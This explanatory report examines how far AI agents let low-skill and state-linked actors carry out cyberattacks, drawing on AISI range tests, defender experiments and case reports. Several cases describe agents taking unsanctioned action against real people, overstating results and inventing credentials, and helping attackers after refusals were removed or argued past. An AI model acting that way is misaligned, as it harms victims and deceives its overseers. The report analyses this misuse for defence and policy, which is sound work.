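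### A practice network of 32 steps

Short tasks test one skill at a time, whereas an intruder has to link many steps across several machines. AISI tests whether agents can do this on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks and defence. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network. Taking full control of it requires 32 steps, starting with a survey of its systems, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The agent begins with access to the network, so the range doesn't test whether it could get in from outside.

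AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports the first complete solution. Mythos Preview finished in 3 of its 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps, half of the operation, even though it was one of the two models that helped to clear all of RAND's shorter challenges.

A later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the first version. It also became the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial control equipment. Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. The first version's 3 successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, at 95% confidence. It matters more that any attempt succeeded, since no model had finished The Last Ones before April.

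AISI concluded from the April result only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. The ranges had no active defenders and few of the protective tools that companies use, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms.

### Zero Energy

AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. It represents the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, and the range follows many standard defensive practices. The designers of earlier ranges had left a weak route for models to find, but Zero Energy had none. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every run they completed. AISI had spent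 five months on the range and expected it to remain unsolved for much longer.

| Range | Model | Runs that reached the final goal |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
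| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. These sums cover only the use of the model, but few criminals would find them prohibitive. The model succeeded in all twelve runs, which would be unlikely if its true success rate were much below 74%, but doesn't prove that it always succeeds.

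Zero Energy had no planted route, which may be the most important part of the result for a user without expertise. The designers of earlier ranges knew a way through, so critics could wonder whether the set-up hinted at it, but here the models had to find their own. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI saw both Astra models form hypotheses, test them and build their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. A person can state a high-level goal without any training, and AISI concluded that the models need nothing more to devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target.

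However, the conditions favoured the models, partly because AISI switched off their cyber safeguards, which an ordinary customer can't do. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A long attack involves many requests, so frequent refusals could stop it or force the user to find ways to continue, which itself takes skill.

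A setup error also let the models start with access to more internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login details, but AISI says they effectively began as an attacker who already had a foothold in the network. The result is therefore strong evidence about how well the models can move through a company's systems, but weak evidence about whether they can break in. AISI plans to test these abilities separately in the next version, with one starting point outside the network and one inside.

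Finally, Zero Energy had automatic security controls but no security team, so nobody investigated alarms, disconnected machines or changed passwords while the model worked. The median run lasted 15.4 hours, so a real team would have had a lot of time to respond if it had noticed anything.

Whether it would have noticed is uncertain. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 52% on evasion, up from 51%. If those scores are a fair guide, the newer model is better at attacking but hardly better at avoiding detection. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. AISI calls Zero Energy hardened too, but the word has no fixed meaning, and the two results probably reflect different levels of protection.

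### Why the results set neither a ceiling nor a floor

AISI describes the Zero Energy result as "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models might do more with other targets or larger budgets. That is reasonable for the models, but it doesn't apply to the people who might misuse them. AISI supplied an unrestricted model, a working scaffold, a foothold in the network and a target that didn't respond. A low-skill actor who lacks any of these might achieve nothing.

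Such a person might also achieve more than the result suggests. AISI's models had no internet access and had to attack one particular network, which specialists had spent months securing. A criminal can look for the weakest of thousands of companies and move on when an attack fails. The criminal may not need full control of a network, since a few stolen files can be enough for extortion.

An example with invented numbers shows how far apart the two kinds of result can be. Suppose an agent takes over 90% of undefended networks once it is inside. Suppose also that it can get inside 5% of companies, that 40% of those have nobody who would notice in time, and that it always fails when somebody does notice. Its success rate per company is then:

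0.90 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.018, or 1.8%.

That 1.8% success rate is one-fiftieth of the figure from the practice range. But an operator who tried 200 companies would succeed three or four times on average, with about a 97% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.982^200). The calculation assumes that each attempt is independent, which would not hold if the AI provider noticed the first few and closed the operator's account before the rest could happen.

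Test scores can also be too high for reasons unrelated to defenders. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model passes by using a shortcut that exists only in the test, such as looking up a published solution, its score overstates what it could do elsewhere. Zero Energy had no published solution, and the models had no internet access.

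An agent may also do things its user never wanted. In 2026, AISI disclosed another incident, in which agents in a routine cyber evaluation took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. If specialists can lose control of an agent during a test, an untrained criminal is unlikely to keep one on its intended target without drawing attention. The agent could harm more people, lead to a quicker arrest, or both.

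### What happens when someone fights back

Some researchers have begun to put defenders into the ranges. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran an attacking agent against the same networks with and without a defending agent, which closed weaknesses, watched for intruders and responded to them during the attack. Across the scenarios, the attacker's success ranged from 41% to 100% without a defender and from zero to 55% with one.

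With the best defensive arrangement, the attacker went from complete success to none in two of the scenarios, one with 6 machines and one with 30. In a military exercise, it went from controlling all 16 machines to controlling none. The defender did less well on a simulated business network, where the attacker advanced at a third of its former speed and gained control of 45% fewer machines, but might still have had enough for extortion.

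These large effects suggest that results from undefended ranges could badly overstate the danger to a company with a competent defender. But the experiment gave the defenders some advantages. In one of the three arrangements, a single defending agent had full administrator rights over every machine, which a cautious company might hesitate to grant. The tests on the 6-machine and 30-machine networks lasted only an hour, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed more than 15 hours to solve Zero Energy, so an attacker with more time might have got further. Several of the researchers also work for Alias Robotics, which has a commercial interest in security agents.

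The researchers did not use novices either. They wrote detailed instructions for the attacking agent and chose the best way to organise it, so an untrained user might have done worse even on the undefended networks.

The experiment dates from April 2026, and both sides have better models now. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues expect the contest to stay balanced because attackers and defenders can draw on the same improvements. But that applies only to companies that use a good defending agent, and a low-skill criminal can choose a company that doesn't. A defending agent can also fail. On the business network, the researchers also tried a smaller model designed to run on a company's own computers. It spotted the attacker ten times faster than the larger model had, but it didn't replace the stolen passwords and it locked itself out of the system. The attacker took 11 of the 13 machines, the same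 number as with no defender.

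## What have low-skill criminals and state-linked groups done with agents?

At least two people who seem to have had little hacking skill used agents to break into real companies and public bodies in 2026. Researchers know this because both attackers left their records where others could find them. In most of the other well-publicised cases, including the state-linked intrusions, the operators were either more skilled or revealed too little for anyone to judge their skill. Outsiders seldom learn whether a break-in made the attacker money.

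Investigators rarely meet the people they write about, so they infer skill from what a person asked an agent to do. This can mislead them, because an expert who trusts an agent may give it the same short, vague instructions as a beginner, and many competent programmers ask AI about things they could look up. Mistakes are better evidence if they are mistakes in the work itself. An attacker who reveals their home address is careless but may still understand networks well.

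It is harder still to work out what the same person would have done without AI. They might have done nothing, attacked fewer targets or hired someone. Any answer is partly a guess, because case reports can only describe what happened.

### Attackers who seemed to know little

The most detailed record comes from OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* (June 2026). An attacker had broken into a server belonging to a friend of the researchers and was using it to run agents against other organisations. The friend copied the attacker's files before cleaning the machine. The files included more than 1,000 sessions with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, along with tools and other material documenting break-ins at 14 or more companies. The other material helps confirm the break-ins, since agents sometimes report successes they haven't had.

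The attacker usually gave a vague instruction and left the rest to Claude Code. The agent looked for exposed systems, identified weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and collected data and passwords. After each success, it also wrote a report estimating what the stolen data was worth. The attacker pointed the agent at targets, kept it going and dealt with its refusals. The two models refused only ten times in all those sessions.

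According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*, the attacker gave himself away by asking Claude to help edit his résumé, which contained his full name and education history, and later confirming his home internet address to the agent. These mistakes show that he was bad at hiding, but the agent supplying most of the method in session after session is better evidence of low technical skill. He wasn't a complete beginner, since he had collected several other people's agent installations and could run them remotely, though an agent may have helped with that too.

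Without AI, he could still have used ready-made scripts, as low-skill criminals did for years, and might have broken into a few companies. Fourteen seems unlikely without the agent, which wrote new code to suit each target. But losing access to Claude alone might not have stopped him. OALABS Research points out that he was using models at least a generation old and could probably have done the same with a less restrictive one.

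The models objected most often when he asked how to turn the stolen data into money, but he eventually got a list of options that included extortion and selling the data. The logs do not confirm that he made money from any of them, so getting paid may have been harder for him than breaking in.

The second attacker seems to have known even less. ThreatRoundup's *A Jailbroken AI Agent Did the Hacking for an Attacker Who Couldn’t* (2026) describes a French-speaking operator who couldn't find his own output files. Over nine days in November, he typed 1,801 plain-language orders to an agent whose refusals someone had removed. The agent wrote the necessary software and attacked more than 50 targets, mostly in Belgium, France and Switzerland. The operator stole an insurer's customer database and the archives of 13 town halls. The security company SOCRadar was able to reconstruct this because he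 had left a server open to the internet.

Those 1,801 orders come to about 200 a day, or up to 36 per target. The agent supplied the expertise, but the operator still had to spend long days instructing it. By contrast, AISI's testers could give the strongest models a goal on a practice network and leave them to work on their own.

The insurer had not patched a known flaw in its software, so the case supports RAND's warning about unskilled people and unpatched systems. Ready-made code to exploit the flaw was already public, so a person with modest skill could have broken in without an agent. But this attacker struggled to find a file, and the attack probably would not have happened without the agent.

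SOCRadar soon found a second server belonging to the same operator. SOCRadar's *BabidiGhost Metabase Takeovers* (2026), published a week after the company's first report, describes four weeks in which the agent took over 1,093 servers. The first report had covered only part of the operation, and other cases known from a single exposed server may be just as incomplete.

An untrained criminal can also use AI to make tools for other criminals. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a UK seller who offered ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, for $400 to $1,200. The seller had been active on criminal forums since at least January 2025. Anthropic inferred from the seller's requests that they apparently could not write or repair the more complex parts without Claude, but it does not report how many sales or victims there were. If the software worked,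 the buyers needed even less skill than the seller. But people could buy ransomware long before language models existed, so AI may have changed who could supply it more than what a beginner could buy.

### The extortion of 17 organisations

In the same August 2025 report, Anthropic made its first prominent claim that a criminal had used an agent to carry out attacks. In about a month, a single operator used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The operator stole data and threatened to publish it. The agent searched for vulnerable systems, moved through networks and helped choose what to take. It then analysed the victims' finances to set ransoms and drafted the demands, which ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000.

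This operator seems to have had some skill. Anthropic calls the operation "sophisticated", although the report also warns about criminals with few technical skills. The operator had given Claude Code a file of preferred methods, with detailed guidance on how to attack and which targets to put first. Anthropic treats the file as a loose guide and credits the agent with many of the tactical and strategic decisions. But someone had to know enough to write the file, or at least to recognise that it was worth using.

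Anthropic's later *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) adds two details that also suggest the extortionist was experienced. The extortionist began with compromised connections into the victims' networks, so the agent did not have to break in by itself. The extortionist also stayed closely involved in directing the work.

In an interview quoted in OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, suggested that one sophisticated person could now use AI to do what might once have taken a team of them. If AI saved labour in this way, the operator could probably have extorted some of these organisations without it, but not 17 in a month.

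Anthropic learned of the attacks by examining activity on its own service, then banned the accounts. It reports the ransom demands but no payments. An AI company can't easily see payments, because victims pay in cryptocurrency and have little reason to announce it.

### A lone hacktivist with 42 targets

Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes a French-speaking hacktivist (someone who breaks into computers for a political cause) who targeted European political parties, news media, think tanks and their software suppliers in the spring of 2026. Working alone, this person targeted 42 organisations and got inside at least 14.

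A main agent managed several others, which surveyed targets, reviewed code and checked findings from different AI models. The hacktivist stole about 140,000 records, some listing people's political opinions, from a political campaign platform, and took a mailbox of 15,000 messages from another victim. With Claude's help, they then built a search engine that combined these records with data from older leaks. Any visitor could search by name for people linked to the targeted political movement.

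The details of the case don't show that this hacktivist started at a low level, though Anthropic presents it as an example of AI turning "low-level" hacktivists into serious threats. The hacktivist built their own program to find and test access keys that other people had exposed, and ran the whole campaign for a month on stolen access to AI models. They also exploited a previously undocumented flaw in website software, with Claude helping to write and debug the code. Anthropic doesn't describe their education or earlier activity, but they seem more likely to have been a capable programmer who could now work without colleagues than an untrained novice.

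Such a person could probably have broken into some of the same organisations without AI. Doing that alone while also building a search engine for tens of millions of records would have been much harder.

The outcome was also more complete than in the extortion cases, because a hacktivist who wants to expose people succeeds by publishing the data and doesn't need a ransom, a buyer or a bank account. When the motive is political, an agent that can break in and organise stolen records may be able to carry out nearly the whole attack.

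### Criminals whose skill is hard to judge

In October 2026, outsiders watched AI agents break into a series of websites as it was happening. Reuters' *How one hacker broke into more than 100 company websites using AI* (2026) describes how Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, scanned the internet for exposed copies of an open-source AI platform and found about two dozen that hackers were using. One belonged to a Chinese-speaking hacker whose agents spent hours at a time probing and breaking into websites, while the hacker did almost none of the work. Reuters reviewed the records itself and identified victims including the manufacturers Deere and Cummins.

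In *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, Forlini (2026) reports that a hacker's agents tried more than 1,200 websites and breached about 100 companies. The hacker spent about $5,000 on models from DeepSeek and Anthropic, or about $50 per company breached. These were real businesses, which partly counters the objection that agents have succeeded only on practice networks. But breaking into a website is usually a much smaller achievement than taking over a company's internal network, and Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took.

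The hacker's skill is also unclear. They could set up the platform and connect it to paid models, but they left it visible to strangers. There is little other evidence of their ability. Skill will become harder to judge as agents improve, because people will do less themselves and so leave less evidence of what they could have done alone.

SOCRadar's *AI Agents Breach Payment Processors* (2026) describes one of the largest reported thefts, in which agents broke into three companies that handle card payments and stole the details of 737,793 cards, along with more than four million other records. The evidence again came from a server that the attacker had left exposed, and again it is unclear whether a beginner was directing the agents. Card details may be easier to profit from than a ransom threat, because criminals have an established market for them. One of the criminals in Anthropic's September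 report ran an online shop that sold them.

That criminal was one of several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for large data thefts followed by extortion. Another suspected affiliate broke into a software supplier and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers, then collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens in about 34 hours. Anthropic says agents did nearly all of the work in that operation. It also says such operators often don't understand the systems they have entered and leave the details to the AI. But these affiliates belonged to an established criminal business. They knew how it worked and how to obtain the stolen passwords they used to begin many of their intrusions.

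In August, Reuters (2026) reported on logs in which hackers from an extortion group called Aur0ra gave short commands to a commercial coding agent. eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says* notes that many of the commands failed at first and that the hackers refined their instructions until some worked. This took some skill, because they had to judge what had gone wrong. Eyal Sela, director of threat intelligence at the security company Gambit, estimated that AI made the hackers "30, 40, 50 percent faster".

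Sela's figure is one of the few published estimates of the difference AI made in a real crime. If it means that the hackers got through 30% to 50% more work in the same time, a ten-day job would have taken about seven days. That would matter to a busy criminal group, but it suggests that the hackers could have carried out the attacks without AI. They also had trouble collecting ransoms. They named at least one victim on the website where they publish stolen data, which Reuters says usually means a ransom attempt has failed.

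Some targets were so weak that attackers may not have needed AI or much skill to break in. ADGM, the Abu Dhabi financial centre, summarised an Amazon investigation into a Russian-speaking criminal who used commercial AI while compromising more than 600 network devices in over 55 countries. The devices had weak passwords and management controls that anyone on the internet could reach. An older script could have tried those passwords, so AI probably helped more with running the campaign across so many countries than with any single break-in.

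Agents also fail against better-protected targets. Anthropic's September report describes a Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to get access to an unreleased Claude model. The criminal tried more than a dozen approaches and all of them failed, although he or she did steal access to other models during the wider campaign.

### A spying campaign run mostly by an agent

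In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic attributes the campaign with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. In its full report, it describes the group as well-resourced and professionally coordinated, so this is not a case of low-skill misuse.

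The group built a scaffold that divided each attack into small technical jobs and passed them to copies of Claude Code. The agents surveyed networks, found and exploited weaknesses, tested stolen passwords and sorted the data by its intelligence value. Most of their tools were ordinary open-source security programs. People chose the targets and decided whether to move from surveying a target to attacking it, whether to use stolen passwords to get deeper into its network, and which data to take.

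Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work during the attacks. The estimate leaves out the building of the scaffold, which may have been where the group's expertise mattered most. It also counts a routine scan the same as a decision on which the whole operation depended.

The human share of the work also depends on what is counted. In one example from Anthropic, the agent worked for one to four hours while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving its plan. The person's share of the total time was between about 1% and 14%, mostly below the 10% to 20% that Anthropic gives for human effort overall.

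Anthropic cites speed as part of its evidence that the agents acted autonomously. At its busiest, the system made several requests a second, too many for a person to have typed each instruction. But a program following a plan written by experts can also send requests very quickly, so speed does not show how much the agents decided for themselves. Anthropic has stronger evidence in the sessions, which it says show Claude choosing where to look next and which passwords to try. Outsiders cannot check this because the company published only descriptions of the sessions.

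Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, such as claiming to have passwords that didn't work. Anthropic says the attackers therefore had to check all the claimed results carefully. That is hard to reconcile with a few minutes of human review for several hours of Claude's work, unless the scaffold did much of the checking or the people spotted false results very quickly. An untrained operator might have believed the false reports and wasted days on them.

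Later events make the general claim more believable, though they can't confirm the percentage. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen attackers of every type it investigated working this way, helped by scaffolds that anyone can download. The October spree is stronger evidence, because Fagerland and Reuters could watch those agents without relying on an AI company's account.

Without AI, the Chinese group would probably still have spied on some of these organisations, using more staff or choosing fewer targets. The campaign showed only that experts could hand most of the work to an agent. Anthropic inferred from it that less experienced groups could "potentially" mount similar attacks, but in November 2025 this was a prediction.

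### Students with a head start

A second group of Chinese-speaking operators, described in the September 2026 report, looks more like amateurs working for a state. Two of them were undergraduates at a university in Hunan. The group targeted about fifty organisations around the world, took student records from an education company, entered a retailer's systems and obtained citizens' details from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Its agents also searched for unknown flaws in security products, and one of these projects found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month.

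The two undergraduates were studying computer and communication engineering. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive cyber operations at another. They would at least qualify as the "moderately skilled actor" in one AI company's capability threshold, so the case is evidence about people with a good foundation, not novices.

The people set the goals, built and maintained the systems, read the results and took over during some intrusions. Agents did much of the searching and testing, and some kept working when nobody was at the keyboard. Without agents, two students with this background could probably still have broken into weak systems, but a small group would have been much less likely to manage several research and spying projects at once. The number of flaws may be too high because "possible" finds may include false alarms, though the group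 confirmed several flaws in one product in its own laboratory.

Anthropic calls the operation espionage and says the group gathered material matching the state's intelligence priorities. This is reasonable evidence of a connection to the state, but it doesn't establish who paid or directed the students. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) simplifies the story, saying at one point that two undergraduates ran the search for flaws. Anthropic describes several operators, two of whom were undergraduates.

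A third state-linked operation in the report involved more obvious expertise. A Russian-speaking operator, whose methods were consistent with those of a known Russian espionage group, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Agents maintained the operator's tools, and when security products detected a tool, agents modified it until it was no longer detected. The operator mainly adjusted the agents' instructions. AI therefore reduced the work that detection creates for a skilled spy, which may do more harm than helping a beginner carry out a simple break-in. Anthropic warns against equating an operation's autonomy with its severity, because people directed every step in several of the most serious compromises it found.

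### North Korean workers who could not do their jobs alone

North Korea has long placed workers in remote technical jobs abroad under false identities to evade sanctions and earn money for the state. In its August 2025 report, Anthropic concluded that some of these workers could not write code, fix errors or even communicate professionally without Claude. The company found them by following up public reports and information shared by other companies, then studying the accounts' requests.

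They used Claude more as an assistant than as an agent working alone. It helped them invent careers, apply for jobs, prepare for interviews and do the work once hired. About 80% of their use was consistent with holding a job. By type of task, 61% concerned the visible parts of websites and apps, 26% general programming, 10% interview preparation and 3% the server software behind a site. These were mostly routine tasks that models could already do fairly well in 2025.

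The people still had to get through interviews, pass on their employers' requests, deliver the results and keep up the false identity. The wider scheme had existed for years and already had solutions to many of the problems that a lone fraudster would face. The people in it resemble the unskilled state employee, who has most of what they need except technical ability.

Anthropic's evidence of low skill is more convincing than a few vague requests would be, because the workers asked about basic software, everyday workplace messages and simple features of the code they were supposed to be writing. But Anthropic could see only what they asked Claude. Better-trained colleagues who needed less help would have asked fewer questions, so this evidence may exaggerate how much the whole workforce had come to depend on Claude.

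North Korea's remote-worker scheme originally ran without AI, using workers who had spent years in specialised training at elite North Korean universities. The need for that training limited how many workers the government could send. If untrained people can now hold the same jobs, it could send more. Anthropic cites an FBI estimate that the whole scheme earns hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but nobody has published how much of that depends on AI.

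Many break-ins stall when the attacker tries to get paid. Fraudulent employment avoids this problem because an employer that is satisfied with the work pays a salary without any threat or negotiation. It is therefore one of the clearer ways to make money from technical skill that an agent supplies, even though it requires no hacking.

### Which cases come to light

These cases are not a fair sample of what people do with agents. Each way of discovering them favours some attackers and hides others.

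| Source of the account | What it shows too often | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| An AI company's own records | Large or unusual operations on that company's models | Failed or dull attempts, and attacks that used other models |
| Logs and servers left exposed | Careless attackers | Careful attackers, whether skilled or not |
| Websites where extortionists publish stolen data | Victims who refused to pay | Victims who paid quietly |

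Anthropic acknowledges that the cases in its September report are "the most notable and novel" it has found, not typical misuse. A beginner who tried to break into systems and failed would not appear in the report. The published cases can't show how often low-skill actors succeed, because nobody knows how many tried. Anthropic's broader study of 832 banned accounts can't provide that number either.

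A company also sees only what happens on its own service. The hacker in the October spree used models from both DeepSeek and Anthropic, so neither company's records would have contained the whole operation. Someone who runs an open-weight model may not appear in any company's records.

Recovered logs have the opposite bias, because they overrepresent unskilled attackers. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* draws on a collection of prompt logs and explains that such evidence exists because "actors make mistakes and chatbots leave artifacts". Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 unskilled and 900 skilled attackers use agents, and that researchers recover logs from 20% of the unskilled and 2% of the skilled. Unskilled attackers would then account for 20 of the 38 recovered cases, or more than half, even though they make up only a tenth of all the attackers.

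This may explain why the two kinds of source give such different impressions. The attackers in Anthropic's intrusion cases tend to look capable and ambitious, while the two least skilled intruders were discovered through files they had failed to protect. Both impressions can be accurate about these people but still be a poor guide to others who misuse agents.

Success rates within a case have similar problems. The hacktivist entered a third of the organisations on the target list, and the October hacker breached about one company for every twelve websites tried. But people noticed these operations partly because they had gone well, and "breached" can mean anything from opening a website's back end to copying a whole database. The lack of confirmed payments also doesn't prove that agents are useless for making money, because AI companies ban people in the middle of their crimes and successful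 extortionists have good reason to keep quiet.

The organisations that publish these accounts have commercial interests in the subject. SOCRadar and NorForge are security companies, and Anthropic sells models that it recommends for defence. But they have evidence that nobody else has, so there would be very little to study without their accounts. The accounts are most trustworthy where someone else has checked the records, as Reuters did in October.

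The cases also lag behind what agents can do. The attacker whose logs OALABS studied was using Claude Opus 4.5. For its September report, Anthropic found no misuse of its strongest Fable and Mythos models, apart from one case of illicit copying of a model's abilities. The models that solved AISI's Zero Energy range were newer than any identified in these crimes.

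## Does the user's own skill still make a difference?

A user's own skill still makes a difference, mainly when the agent goes wrong. Two studies from the summer of 2026 disagree less than they seem to about how much it matters, because they measured different things. In June, Anthropic researchers rated how worrying each banned account's use of Claude was, and found that technical skill was only weakly related to the rating. In August, Cisco's threat-intelligence team, Talos, published its reading of logs that attackers had left behind. It looked at what came of the attackers' use of AI and concluded that skill "largely determines" what people achieve with it.

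### How Anthropic scores an account

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) scored each of the 832 banned accounts from 0 to 100 by adding three component scores.

| Part | Points | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clear bad intent, technical sophistication, links to known attackers, efforts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | A model that can do the harm requested, and an interface that can automate it |
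| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or possible consequences, as judged by safety classifiers and investigators |

"Vulnerability" here refers to the AI model, not the victim's computers. Claude itself grades technical sophistication based on the person's prompts and tools.

Security specialists traditionally calculate risk by multiplying threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero in any of them makes the risk zero. Multiplying makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, because an attack that lacks an essential ingredient fails. But Anthropic wanted to know which accounts most deserved attention, and multiplying would have hidden some of them.

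Guru and colleagues give two examples. In the first, an inexperienced user experimenting with a coding agent accidentally produces a working program that could spread from computer to computer. Because the user meant no harm, multiplying the scores gives zero, even though the model has made something dangerous. In the second, someone with openly malicious aims builds working malware, but there is no sign yet of a victim. With invented scores of 30 for threat, 25 for vulnerability and 0 for impact, adding gives 55 and multiplying gives 0.

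Because the score is a sum, it doesn't predict whether an attack will work, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. Someone whose malware never reaches a victim could score higher than someone who robs a company with a few simple requests.

### What a correlation of 0.28 means

To test whether skill mattered, the researchers removed technical sophistication from the score and compared it with the rest, so that they weren't comparing skill partly with itself. The correlation was 0.28, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring it gives about 0.08, so differences in skill account for only about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score.

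Skilled people didn't use Claude for many more kinds of task either. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled used it for about 16 distinct attack techniques on average and the most skilled for about 20. This is good evidence that beginners now attempt a wide range of techniques, but poor evidence that they do them well, because techniques were counted whether or not they worked.

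The correlation could also be low even if skill had a large effect on results, because much of the remaining score describes the model and the interface. These are the same for a beginner and an expert who use the same product, and about 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code.

Claude may also have misjudged people's skill, since experts sometimes give an agent instructions as vague as a beginner's. Random errors like this pull a correlation towards zero. If half of the variation in Claude's grades were error, the true correlation would be about 0.28 / √0.5, or 0.40. Other errors, such as a tendency to give an alarming case high marks for everything, could raise the measured correlation.

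The choice of accounts is another problem. The sample includes only accounts that Anthropic caught, banned and had enough detail about to identify the techniques used. If accounts tend to attract attention when the user looks skilled or the harm looks serious, unskilled people who did little harm would mostly be missing. The unskilled people in the sample would then look more dangerous than unskilled people in general, which would weaken the correlation. The best attackers may be missing too. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* argues that the data probably understate what they do.

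Guru and colleagues checked whether the high scores depended on Claude's skill grades, and they didn't. Without those grades, the top six accounts stayed in the same order and the overall ranking barely changed. But this is weak evidence on whether skill matters, since removing one small part of a 100-point score seldom changes a ranking much.

The best predictor of a high score was what people used Claude for. Two-thirds of the accounts used it to write malware, which is mostly preparation. Only 54 used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network, and they scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample.

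### Why more accounts looked risky

The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Nearly all of this rise must have been from low to medium. Verizon's annual report on security breaches used an earlier version of the data, covering 793 accounts over 11 months. According to *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (jcmunera, 2026), less than 1% of those accounts, or seven at most, were high or critical risk. If many accounts scored just below the line between low and medium, a small rise in scores could have moved a lot of them into medium.

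Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may also have contributed. If Anthropic got better at spotting people who were already inside a victim's network, more of them would have entered the sample even if nobody's behaviour had changed. The researchers also point out that use of Claude to find user accounts inside a compromised network rose by 8.9%, while use for phishing fell by 8.6%. But better detection of intruders could have produced the same shift. Coding agents improved a lot during the year, so some of the increase is probably real, though we can't tell how much from the data.

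Most of the techniques these people asked for were already known. The typical technique in Verizon's analysis appeared in 55 known malicious programs, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none. AI was therefore giving beginners methods that experienced attackers had used for years and defenders already knew how to detect. According to CGTN (2026), Verizon warned that this assessment might soon be out of date, and its data did not cover Anthropic's Mythos model.

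### What Talos saw beginners make

Cisco Talos found that beginners could get AI to build working malicious tools, but the tools did little and the beginners could hardly repair or improve them. Skilled people used the same kinds of models to build effective attack platforms and systems for finding unknown software flaws.

One beginner wanted a tool for knocking websites offline by flooding them with traffic. The user knew what the tool should do but seemed to understand little about programming, and asked the model basic questions about the code it had written. The model supplied a working version, but then machines failed to connect properly and the program was too large for the server. The user complained to the model about these faults, which a programmer could have tried to fix alone. After several more rounds of changes, the model began to object, and the user had to keep arguing with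 it to get more done. The user still seems to have controlled nearly 2,000 internet-connected televisions, so the tool could have done real damage despite serious faults.

Another operator knew a lot about sending email in bulk but had limited programming skills. He left nearly all the engineering to an agent, sometimes with instructions as short as "u do it". The agent built a large and unreliable system. The feature that proves to email providers that a message is genuine was broken throughout the period covered by the logs, and the agent spent much of its time fixing problems it had caused. But the operator knew what normal email statistics look like, so he could tell when the software was wrong even though he couldn't have written it. When a report showed that all 2,050 messages had been delivered, he recognised that this was implausible and told the agent to investigate.

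A French-speaking operator, whom Talos considers a novice-to-intermediate programmer, used AI to turn published research into a system for stealing passwords and access keys. Its target list had 9,180 machines, and the files Talos recovered held data from 54 of them, about 0.6%. The code mislabelled security flaws, and some features didn't work as advertised. Even so, 54 victims is a lot for someone who has shown no sign of being able to find such flaws alone.

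At the other extreme, Talos describes a group that divided the work among more than a dozen specialised agents. The agents could go from first surveying a target to gaining lasting access without human involvement, and they compromised a series of organisations, mostly in Southeast Asia.

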